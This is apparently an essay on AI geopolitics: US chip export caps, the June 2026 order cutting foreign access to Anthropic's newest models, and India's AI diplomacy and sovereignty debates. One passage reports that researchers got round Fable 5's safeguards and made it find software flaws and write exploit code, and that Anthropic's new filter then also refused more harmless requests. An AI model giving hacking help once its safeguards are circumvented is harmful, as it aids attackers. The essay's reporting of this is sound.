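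Malaysia was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). After the American regulation appeared, the government said Malaysian data centres must comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It also asked Washington to clarify the requirements so that it could notify 117 approved projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the regulation for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Malaysia had no vote on the regulation, though anyone may send comments to the Commerce Department until January 2027.

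### Unequal access without a cap

Access to AI chips was already very unequal before anyone proposed a national quota. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins studied the six largest cloud companies, three American and three Chinese. For each company's cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, they recorded which Nvidia AI chips customers could rent in October 2023. They also interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

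The six companies had 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered the chips. Of those 101, 27 were in China and 22 in the United States, together almost as many as in the rest of the world. Nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip. Eight of them were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the other countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North" was the fifteen countries with the H100 or the A100, a 2020 chip suited to training. All but India were in the Global North. The "Compute South" was thirteen countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, that had only the V100, a 2017 chip better suited to running models than training them. The remaining countries were the "Compute Desert", where none of the six companies rented out any of these chips. South Africa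 was the only African country with any cloud region.

The census measured what cloud companies offered, not how many chips a country had, so a region with fifty H100s counted the same as one with fifty thousand. It also left out private data centres, government supercomputers and Google's own AI chips. The categories can therefore mislead. For example, the table puts Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, in the Compute South. The experts thought American regions probably had more of each chip, so a full count might have shown a wider gap.

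Lehdonvirta and colleagues saw export controls as an obvious reason for China's lack of H100s but not for Brazil's or South Africa's. They suggested that Nvidia's newest chips reached American data centres first. Large AI developers had also started out in the United States, so cloud companies concentrated their best hardware there. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training work to those data centres with little loss of speed. Money and electricity don't fully explain the pattern either. Norway is rich and has plenty of hydropower, but in 2023 none of the six companies rented out these chips there.

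### When a cap would matter

A country can use only as many chips as the tightest of several limits allows:

usable chips = the smallest of (chips it can pay for, chips it can power, chips that sellers will supply, chips that the rules permit)

An export cap directly reduces a country's access to chips only if the country could otherwise buy and power more chips than the cap allows. CSIS estimated that the full allocation of 50,000 H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, before buildings, networks or staff. With cooling and other equipment, each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the full allocation would need about 70 megawatts, or about 3% of Kenya's peak electricity demand. Kenya could probably supply the power, but it seems unlikely that anyone there would have spent $1.25 billion on AI chips by 2027. The quota would therefore have made little difference to Kenya, and probably to most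 of the 120 capped countries, from 2025 to 2027.

Malaysia, by contrast, planned 3,500 megawatts of data center capacity. CSIS expected nearly half of it to suit advanced AI chips, enough for more than a million H100s. Approved operators could have installed many of these chips outside the cap, but local companies and those serving Chinese customers would have reached it quickly. India and the Gulf states might have reached it too. The ladder-pulling objection is strongest here, because the cap would have hurt the few latecomers that had begun to catch up.

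The limits also affect one another. A bank may refuse to finance a data centre if Washington might block its chips, so a rule can reduce funding before anyone reaches a quota. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, when no cap was in force. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that investors and lenders began to reassess the risks after the November regulation. If projects without Chinese customers also lose their funding, the regulation will have done more damage than the number of refused licences would show.

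## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American chip rules had already limited what other countries could build, but this order cut off access to finished models. It applied to Germans and Japanese as much as to Indians and Kenyans. The government lifted it eighteen days later.

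### How access opened and closed

In early April Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. They soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, an internet company in the programme, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before it could start.

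A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

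Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates on which access returned:

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A few trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | A set of American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The same American organisations, with talks under way about the rest |

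OpenAI faced a milder restriction. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

### The fifteen countries

Anthropic did not name the countries it added on 2 June, but the Financial Times named fourteen: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* attributes the list to one person familiar with the matter. Britain is not on it, perhaps because Anthropic had already promised Mythos to British banks in April (Bloomberg, *Anthropic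 Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026).

India is the only developing country among the fourteen. None is in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, though the countries the newspaper did not name might include one that is. All but Switzerland and India were also among the 18 favoured allies in the abandoned 2025 plan to ration chips. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) reports that the Indian recipients were the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and the government's computer emergency team.

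Anthropic chose partners by how much damage an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A bank that served everyone in Kenya would still fall well short of that figure. The criterion is reasonable for a company with limited staff, and repairs to widely used software protect Kenyans too. But nobody in the programme would have been looking for flaws in software that only Kenyan banks use.

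### The legal basis and the security reasons

The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judged that it most likely rested on a 2018 export-control law. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such "is informed" letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas this order covered every foreigner. The publicly known concern was hacking, which is hard to fit under a power over weapons of mass destruction.

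The letter that ended the restrictions supports this reading. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that in the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence to export the models. The letter also mentioned "deemed" exports, the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The June order restricted who could use the models, which went further than the 2025 chip plan's restrictions on who could hold a model's trained parameters.

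According to Anthropic, the government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the test with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. The company then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to harmless requests being refused more often.

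This account is one-sided, because Anthropic wanted its product back on sale and the government has not published its evidence. If it is accurate, the order did little for security, because a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model. The government had a better case for restricting Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But only a few trusted partners had access to Mythos 5 before the order.

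Anthropic did not deny that a government should be able to block a dangerous model, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the cut-off ten days later created such licensing in practice, because every other developer now knew what could happen if it refused a request. The article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

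### What India lost and how it responded

India was Anthropic's second-largest market, with 5.8% of use of the Claude website, according to The Wire. The day before the order, TCS had announced it would train 50,000 employees to use Claude. Infosys and HCLTech had also recently made deals with Anthropic and OpenAI (Business Today, *Indian IT's AI partnerships face first sovereignty scare*, 2026).

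The immediate damage seems to have been small. Indian customers lost a model that had been on sale for three days and kept the older ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described the TCS deal as "in limbo", but the deal covered Claude in general, and most Claude models still worked. ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported that Indian technology experts saw no direct effect on the first day but urged companies to treat the order as a warning. At least one start-up, Onetab.ai, reported an effect on its business. Its founder, Saket Dandotia, said that using several suppliers gives a company more time but does not make it independent.

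The order had more effect on the argument over what India should build. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, had already warned of "technological colonisation", and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) judged that the order strengthened that warning. The article contrasted him with Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, who had promoted India as the world's capital for finding uses for AI. Raghavan had a commercial interest in the argument because Sarvam sells Indian-made models, but the order showed that the risk was real.

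India's government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy and recommend how to fill them, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. It wanted India to be able to develop and run AI with its own infrastructure and workforce, and planned more domestic data centres. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) pointed out that India also depends on foreign chips and software frameworks. A data centre in Mumbai full of Nvidia chips would help if Washington cut off American models again, but India would still need American permission to expand it.

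Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argued instead that trying to match the best models would waste money, because India lacks the computing power and has no domestic chip industry to supply it. He thought India's real strength was its market, which is too important for any global AI company to ignore. He cited a survey in which 41% of Indian workers used AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. He therefore recommended that India use several foreign suppliers, subsidise computing power and bargain for guaranteed access.

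This argument is weak because the US government made the decision, and Anthropic did not want to leave India. The government does not lose revenue when Indian customers cancel their subscriptions. India's large market gives it influence over companies, which may lobby Washington on its behalf, but that influence did not prevent the cut-off in June.

The cut-off may have helped India get a promise afterwards. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that on 25 June S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, said American officials had responded to Indian worries about an AI "kill switch". He described an understanding that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". This is an Indian official's account of a conversation, not a published commitment, and the promise covers only technology that India already has.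 Krishnan said the Americans were considering a review of models before release, and the United States could use such a review to keep a new model from India without breaking the promise. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to its vetted partners.

### Losing a model and losing the means to build one

The order stopped people from using two models without limiting anyone's ability to build one. Sarvam could train as large a model on 13 June as on 11 June. A chip cap has the opposite effect, because a country that cannot import enough chips to train a frontier model can still subscribe to someone else's.

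The June order is an odd example of ladder-pulling, because it cut off foreign access to American models, while the objection is about rules that stop countries from building their own. If English manufacturers had refused to sell to Germany, they would have protected its young factories much as List's tariffs were meant to. The order likewise gave Indian customers a reason to consider Sarvam, an Indian developer, and RANE warned that American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

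Still, a long cut-off could slow AI developers too, because they can use a strong model to write code or produce synthetic training data. Without it, they would have to work more slowly or use a weaker one. A country without an AI company comparable to Moonshot also loses more when a foreign supplier withdraws.

A government worried about losing access needs different protection from one that wants to compete at the frontier. It can sign contracts with suppliers in several countries and keep open-weight models on servers at home, where no foreign government can switch them off. If it has done both, training a national frontier model adds little protection unless that model is better than the best one the government can download. India's plan for local data centres is therefore probably a better answer to the June order than trying to build an Indian equivalent of Fable.

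### The frontier premium

How much a country loses in a cut-off depends on what it can use instead. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, an article written with two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best AI systems and open or other cheap alternatives. A rough formula for the cost of losing access is:

cost = (value of the best model − value of the best substitute) × length of the cut-off + cost of switching

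In June the first two values were close for most people, because they could go back to the model they had used the week before. The cut-off was also short. A Kenyan company that translates documents would hardly have noticed it, and might notice little even in a year-long cut-off if a free model translates well enough.

The premium is much larger when users compete with someone who has the better model. A bank's defences must withstand the strongest tools its attackers can get, so a model that was good enough last year may not be good enough now. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Organisations without access to such a model would have to spend that time searching for flaws with weaker tools.

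Commercial rivalry can have a similar effect. If an American software company can use Fable 5 and TCS can't, even a modest difference in quality might decide a contract. This did not happen in June, because Anthropic had cut off its American customers too.

Winter-Levy and colleagues combine the frontier premium with the speed of AI progress to describe four possible futures. The worst for a country without its own frontier models is probably "Chokepoint World", in which progress is fast and the premium is large. One or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy, and the United States has the motive and the means to restrict access to them. Winter-Levy recommends that countries find a position in the AI supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. But South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need, lost access in June along with everyone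 else. Such leverage might shorten a cut-off or win an exemption from the next one, but few late-developing countries have any.

### How much the episode proves

The June order, on which no foreign government had a vote, is good evidence that a customer can lose access to AI overnight for reasons that have nothing to do with the customer. It supports the second premise of the ladder-pulling objection, that building the technology brings security that buying it does not.

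The cut-off is weak evidence that the United States wanted to hold back poorer countries. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) noted that the order treated the richest allies just as badly. It also hurt an American company's sales. Some observers suspected that the real target was Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggest that the administration was worried about more than one company, but neither explanation involves a plan to keep India or Kenya behind.

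The restrictions were brief, but the government kept the power to impose them again. In July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) carried a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the administration had begun deciding which organisations got early access to new models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. In August, the administration reportedly finished a framework for frontier models but kept it secret. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), this leaves open, among other questions, whether companies may still share their models with foreign governments.

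The June order banned only foreigners, but for two weeks it worked almost like a universal ban, only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. When the government began to restore Mythos 5 on 26 June, American organisations got it first. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could cut off only foreign customers, and the government would face much less pressure at home to lift it.

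## India's position on international AI restrictions

The Indian government's position on AI rules is milder than the ladder-pulling objection. It asks for access to models, common standards and a larger say for developing countries. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unequal, but the comparison between that treaty and AI rules comes mainly from Indian academics and columnists, who disagree about what lesson to draw from it.

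### What the government has signed and said

In November 2023, India and 27 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, in Britain. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Ajmal IAS Academy, a coaching site for Indian civil-service candidates, says India committed at Bletchley and in Seoul in 2024 to testing advanced AI for safety. That overstates the Bletchley text, which set no limits and created no legal duties.

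Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke about frontier models on 17 June 2026, five days after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest ones. In remarks on the government website PMIndia, he argued that no country can be secure in cyberspace unless all are, and that access should therefore be broad. He then asked more narrowly that "democratic nations should have access to such AI models" to protect their critical infrastructure. He also wanted common standards and testing frameworks, citing civil aviation and shipping as examples of global rules that benefit every country. He did not ask for slower development or object to safety rules.

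The choice of aviation is revealing because a country can accept international safety rules for aircraft without giving up the right to build them, although very few countries build large airliners. Equal standards for AI would protect India's right to try to build frontier systems but would not lower the cost of doing so.

India's Permanent Mission to the UN took a similar line in *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, issued before the General Assembly opened in September. The paper sets out an approach called MANAV, in which the N stands for national sovereignty. It calls for the "primacy of Member States" in shaping AI rules and for wider access to AI resources. On climate change, the paper invokes "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that countries share a problem but richer ones must do more about it. Its paragraph on AI does not apply this principle, which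 India could use to ask the countries leading in AI to accept stricter limits than latecomers.

External Affairs Minister S. Jaishankar came closest to the ladder-pulling objection on 26 September, when he told the General Assembly, "We believe in the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem." Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026), a news-agency report, says he was referring to countries developing and using AI models in line with their own goals. He was not claiming an exemption from rules, so a government could respect this right and still require safety tests before release, as governments do with medicines.

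Indian officials have been more willing to support restrictions on how people use AI, which do not stop a latecomer from building a model. At a September meeting on maritime security, Jaishankar warned that more autonomous systems at sea would leave less time for decisions and make it harder to establish responsibility for incidents, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reported that India called for human oversight of AI in war in November.

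### The Delhi summit and its declaration

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series begun at Bletchley to be held in the Global South. The Carnegie Endowment says the series had moved from existential risks towards the practical effects of AI. The summit's themes were people, planet and progress.

More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which presents AI as a global public good that no one should monopolise. The declaration is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, and the United States said at the time that it "rejects global governance of AI", according to Civil Society Online.

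James Görgen, a Brazilian public-policy specialist, complained in *The Squandered Opportunity in India* (2026) that the declaration never mentions the Global South or developing countries. It contains nothing on technology transfer or compulsory licences, which would oblige companies to share their models. He also objected that it moved responsibility away from the United Nations towards arrangements that include companies alongside governments. Brazil's President Lula shared his reservation about the missing references to the UN, but his government endorsed the text at the last minute.

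According to Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation*, the researcher Marília Maciel similarly concluded that India broadened the debate but left many of its priorities to working groups and voluntary schemes. In *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was more favourable, holding that the summit had shown how to put their needs at the heart of the global agenda. These judgements can both be right, because a country can set an agenda without securing commitments. The summit partly addressed the complaint that developing countries have too little voice, but it did not provide any of them with chips.

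Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs. The group, which included no companies, wrote a guidance note listing the issues that a national AI policy should address, and 22 countries endorsed it. In the interview *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he said that almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive version. Stronger rules therefore faced resistance from developing countries that wanted to stay free to regulate as they chose, as well as hostility from the United States.

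The leading AI companies made separate commitments to publish data on how people use their models and to take account of the Global South, though two companies declined to sign. The commitments did not restrict what the companies could build. Ravindran valued the usage data because a government cannot plan for changes in employment without knowing where its people use AI.

### The Trusted AI Commons

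Ravindran's group also proposed the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of benchmarks, testing methods and advice for countries with little money or data. India agreed to host it. A ministry testing an AI system for farmers, for example, could find suitable tools there, according to *Guardrails in AI growth to protect developing nations*, an article from Civilsdaily, another coaching site.

Free tests in Hindi or Swahili could make it cheaper for small developers to comply with safety rules. But the summit did not give the Commons enough money to develop any tests. In June, when the Commons had not yet opened, Ravindran said it would begin by gathering existing tests.

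Ajmal IAS Academy makes a much larger claim, that countries without supercomputers could log in and build their own AI. Ravindran's description does not support this. A library of tests helps a country check a model it already has, but training a new one still takes chips, engineers and data. The Commons is therefore poor compensation for accepting limits on AI development, and India did not present it as compensation.

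### Who makes the nuclear comparison

The same coaching site warns of a "VIP Club" in which rich countries declare only themselves responsible enough for advanced AI, as it says they did with nuclear technology. It cites an essay by Ravindran, but the wording is the site's and makes him sound more hostile to international rules than he is.

The original appears to be an Indian Express article of 22 June 2026, which Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026) also summarises. Ravindran, the only Indian on the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, says that many countries in Asia and Africa cannot write strong rules of their own and risk becoming "digital colonies", so he wants a global minimum that would protect them. He also suggests that AI may need treaties like those on biological and chemical weapons, because criminals could use it to make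 such weapons. Civilsdaily's version does include the worry that global rules could reserve unrestricted development for certain countries or companies, but mixes it with the site's own analysis. Judging by these summaries, he seems to support global rules but want them to avoid repeating the nuclear precedent.

Ravindran led the committee that drafted India's domestic AI guidelines, but he does not speak for the foreign ministry. In the interview, he noted that a few countries had controlled dangerous technologies before. When his interviewer said that a small number of countries held the most capable models, he corrected the number to "two countries." He thought India should "try to join those two countries if at all possible" instead of only negotiating for access. His view is very close to Jaswant Singh's 1998 position that India deserved the same protection as the nuclear powers.

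Columnists have drawn different lessons from the same history. A February 2026 column, summarised in Vision IAS's *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026), recalled that the physicist Homi Bhabha led the first UN conference on peaceful atomic energy in 1955 and argued there that developing countries should have access to it. India built its own programme with Western help. StriveEdge IAS's *AI Geopolitics* adds that after the mid-1960s India misread world politics, lost access to foreign technology and fell behind, while China and South Korea built competitive nuclear industries. On this view, India's mistake was letting itself become isolated.

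In a policy brief for an Indian research institute, Siddhartha takes almost the opposite view, arguing that export controls spurred India and other former colonies to develop technology themselves. If isolation held India back, it should accept some unwelcome conditions to stay on good terms with its suppliers, but if export controls made it stronger, it can refuse them without serious harm. Neither account is conclusive, because nobody knows how India's nuclear industry would have grown with free access to foreign technology.

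Others in India admire the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which their government rejected. The Pioneer's *Global AI framework* proposed it as one possible model for governing AI. The nuclear precedent is thus common in Indian commentary, but both supporters and critics of international AI restrictions use it. The main official statements of 2026 do not rely on it, and Modi's comparison with aviation points towards rules that apply to everyone.

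### The IndiaAI Mission and Chariot-1

The government's IndiaAI Mission, which makes computing power cheaper for Indian developers and supports Indian models, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion). Ajmal IAS Academy describes a network of 10,000 chips, but the public pool had grown well past that by the end of 2025. The whole budget would buy only about as many H100s as the abandoned American plan would have allowed India over three years, with nothing left for staff or electricity. At this level of spending, India's budget limits its ambitions at the frontier at least as much as any foreign rule does.

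On 26 November 2026, S. Krishnan of the IT ministry launched Chariot-1, a set of language models and a speech model. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams that the IndiaAI Mission chose to build national models, trained them from scratch in India, according to Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The largest language model has about 11 billion parameters, of which 4 billion are active for each token, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026). The smallest has 745 million and can run on a phone. The speech model covers English and ten Indian languages.

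Faisal calls these India's first homegrown foundation models, though Sarvam had already trained larger ones in the country. Chariot-1 is far from the frontier. Even on 12 trillion tokens, the amount Sarvam used, its training would have taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, a small fraction of what triggers Europe's heavier duties. Its designers wanted useful speech and text in languages that foreign companies may serve badly. None of the compute thresholds now in force for frontier models would hinder that work.

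Indian developers also use foreign models when it suits them. In November, Bordoloi (2026) noted in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* that Sarvam, whose co-founder had warned of technological colonisation, was offering models from China. He still thought India's position in AI was better than most people believed. For a company with customers, sovereign AI (models and infrastructure under a country's own control) may mean choosing among several foreign suppliers as well as building at home.

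### Joining Pax Silica

India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact for chips, minerals and energy, on 20 February, during the Delhi summit. Krishnan signed for India, the twelfth member. Görgen reports that the US State Department has offered members a "concierge service", in which American diplomats help them buy advanced chips. He contrasts the 88 countries that endorsed broad principles in Delhi with the twelve whose pact could affect who gets hardware. Brazil endorsed the principles but was not a member of the pact.

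He saw India's decision to join Pax Silica as evidence of its real priority. The pact excludes most of the developing countries India claims to speak for, and India belongs to BRICS with China and Brazil. Maciel, too, thought the pact might bring India investment and technology while tying AI more closely to rival blocs.

India's diplomacy on nuclear weapons and the UN Security Council invites the same criticism. India denounced the NPT as unequal, then accepted an exemption for itself alone in 2008. It has also long criticised the make-up of the Security Council while seeking a permanent seat. In each case India could say it was correcting an injustice, but the correction would have left most other countries in the same position.

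Modi's appeal for "democratic nations" fits this pattern. Supporters of the 2008 exemption also pointed to India's democracy. A rule that gave only democracies access to frontier models would admit India but exclude many developing countries, whose hospitals and banks face the same hackers. Such a rule would also be uncomfortably close to the test of responsibility that Ajmal IAS Academy fears, with India among the favoured countries.

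India can fairly reply that a government's first duty is to its own people, and that refusing American chips would not have given Kenya any. It also has more influence over the pact's rules as a member than it would outside. But it has not used that position to propose an equal limit on the leaders, although it called for a non-discriminatory nuclear treaty in 1965. Neither Modi's June remarks nor the AI paragraph of the priorities paper contains a comparable proposal. On the evidence so far, India objects more to being left out of unequal arrangements than to the arrangements themselves.

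Membership in Pax Silica has not guaranteed India access either. India had been a member for almost four months when the June order cut off its companies along with everyone else's. Krishnan reported an assurance afterwards, but it is not a published commitment.

### The Indian case for limits

Some Indian analysts want restrictions on frontier AI for India's own sake. *India's AI Gambit*, a report by the think tank NatStrat, argues that models able to help design chemical or biological weapons, or break into computer systems, threaten India if terrorists get them. It adds that India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leading companies because it provides them with so many customers and workers, and so much data.

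Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* went further and proposed a limit designed to suit latecomers. India would rally the Global South behind a worldwide cap of 10²⁸ operations for training a model, initially for ten years with a review after five. The article called this an inverse NPT (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) because the cap would restrain those furthest ahead and leave the others free to catch up. It said the cap was 100,000 times the compute Indian models then used. The cap is about 14,000 times the compute used for Sarvam 105B, a newer model.

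If training compute quadrupled every year, a developer starting from Sarvam 105B would take almost seven years to reach the cap, while one starting from xAI's Grok 3 would take under two and a half. India could therefore support such a cap without giving up much and, if it found the money, narrow the gap with the leaders while they were held at the cap. Supporting the cap is a much better answer to the charge of nuclear apartheid than demanding an exemption for India.

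The proposal is weaker as a safety measure because a training limit of 10²⁸ operations would do nothing about today's models, which already find and exploit serious software flaws after far less training. Lowering the limit enough to prevent such abilities would bring it closer to the scale of the models Indian developers hope to build.

BasisPoint Insight's *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?* proposed that India press the United States and China into talks modelled on Cold War arms control. It argued that India must first build capable models of its own to be heard. It also opposed open-weight models, because users can strip out their safeguards. Ravindran considers open models a net benefit for safety. This disagreement may matter more to Indian developers than the cap, because a ban on releasing open models would immediately affect what they can use, while a cap of 10²⁸ would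 not affect them for years.

### Adoption and the calls for a slowdown

The case for putting adoption first rests on India's unmet needs. Ravindran argued in his interview that AI could improve basic health care, schooling and public services for hundreds of millions of people, and that it would have been wrong to open the Delhi summit with a "0.0001 percent" risk of extinction. He used the figure rhetorically, not as an estimate, and it does not rebut the view that the danger is much greater. He also said that the risks had changed within weeks, and that India now had to repair its software quickly and depended on other countries' frontier models to do it.

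CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reported a similar view from analysts in October. They said India is not yet pushing the frontier, so spreading AI more widely and managing the consequences are more pressing. This justifies giving a slowdown little attention, but hardly justifies opposing one. If training of more powerful models stopped tomorrow, Indian hospitals and schools could spend years putting existing models to use. But they would lose later improvements, some of which might make good models cheaper or better at Indian languages.

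Slower frontier AI development might also help India's software industry, which sells the work of large numbers of engineers to foreign clients. *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (Lan, 2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a net loss of 1,427 jobs in one quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. That is tiny for such a large industry, and software exports still grew by 8.2% over the 2025–26 fiscal year. But if AI begins to replace this work on a large scale, India will have an economic reason to want slower development.

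The government has so far taken neither side. In September, as Finland and Norway led a call for closer international oversight of frontier models, Jaishankar told ministers from the Global South that AI must not create new divides and urged them to raise their concerns together, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). In Prokerala's account of his General Assembly speech four days later, he neither endorsed nor condemned a slowdown.

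Indian newspapers published bolder advice. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the government to act now and shape AI safety through its own legislation, and Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) argued that India could not be a bystander to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Staying uncommitted keeps India on good terms with Washington and with the rest of the Global South, but it also lets other governments draft any limits first.

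## Dependency theory and digital colonialism as critiques of AI rule-making

Indian commentators who warn of "digital colonies" are drawing on dependency theory, which economists and sociologists developed mainly in Latin America from the late 1940s. It holds that poor countries stay poor partly because of how they trade with rich ones. List and Chang objected to rich countries closing a route to wealth, whereas dependency theorists thought that ordinary trade could keep a country behind even without such barriers. Followers of dependency theory now apply the argument to low-paid data work, foreign software and the choice of which dangers count as AI safety.

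### Prebisch and Singer on raw materials

In May 1950 two economists connected with the United Nations, Raúl Prebisch of Argentina and the German-born Hans Singer, published much the same idea. Toye and Toye (2012), in *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis*, define it as the claim that raw materials lose value against manufactured goods over the long run. Economists call this a worsening of the terms of trade:

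terms of trade = price of a country's exports ÷ price of its imports

Prebisch divided the world into an industrial centre and a periphery that supplied it with food and raw materials. In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, Prebisch (1950) printed British trade figures showing that an amount of raw materials that bought 100 units of manufactures in 1876–80 bought only 64.1 in 1936–38. Standard economics implied the reverse. As industry became more efficient, its goods would get cheaper and a coffee grower would get more of them for each sack, so the periphery would not need factories.

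In his numerical example, output per worker rises by 20% in raw materials and by 60% in industry, and each sector contributes half of the finished product.

| | Raw-material producers | Industrial producers |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Output per worker later | 120 | 160 |
| Finished goods they can buy if prices fall in line with costs | 140 | 140 |
| Finished goods they can buy if industrial incomes rise by 80% | 112 | 168 |

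In the last row, incomes in industry rise faster than productivity, while incomes in raw materials only keep pace with it. Raw-material producers' terms of trade fall from 100 to 93.3, so their extra 20% of output buys only 12% more goods (120 × 0.933 = 112). They are still better off, but most of the gain goes to industry.

Prebisch attributed the pattern to the strength of organised labour. Workers in the centre won higher wages in a boom and resisted cuts in a slump, so businesses saved money by paying less for raw materials, whose producers were too poorly organised to resist. Singer also pointed out that as people grow richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on these goods.

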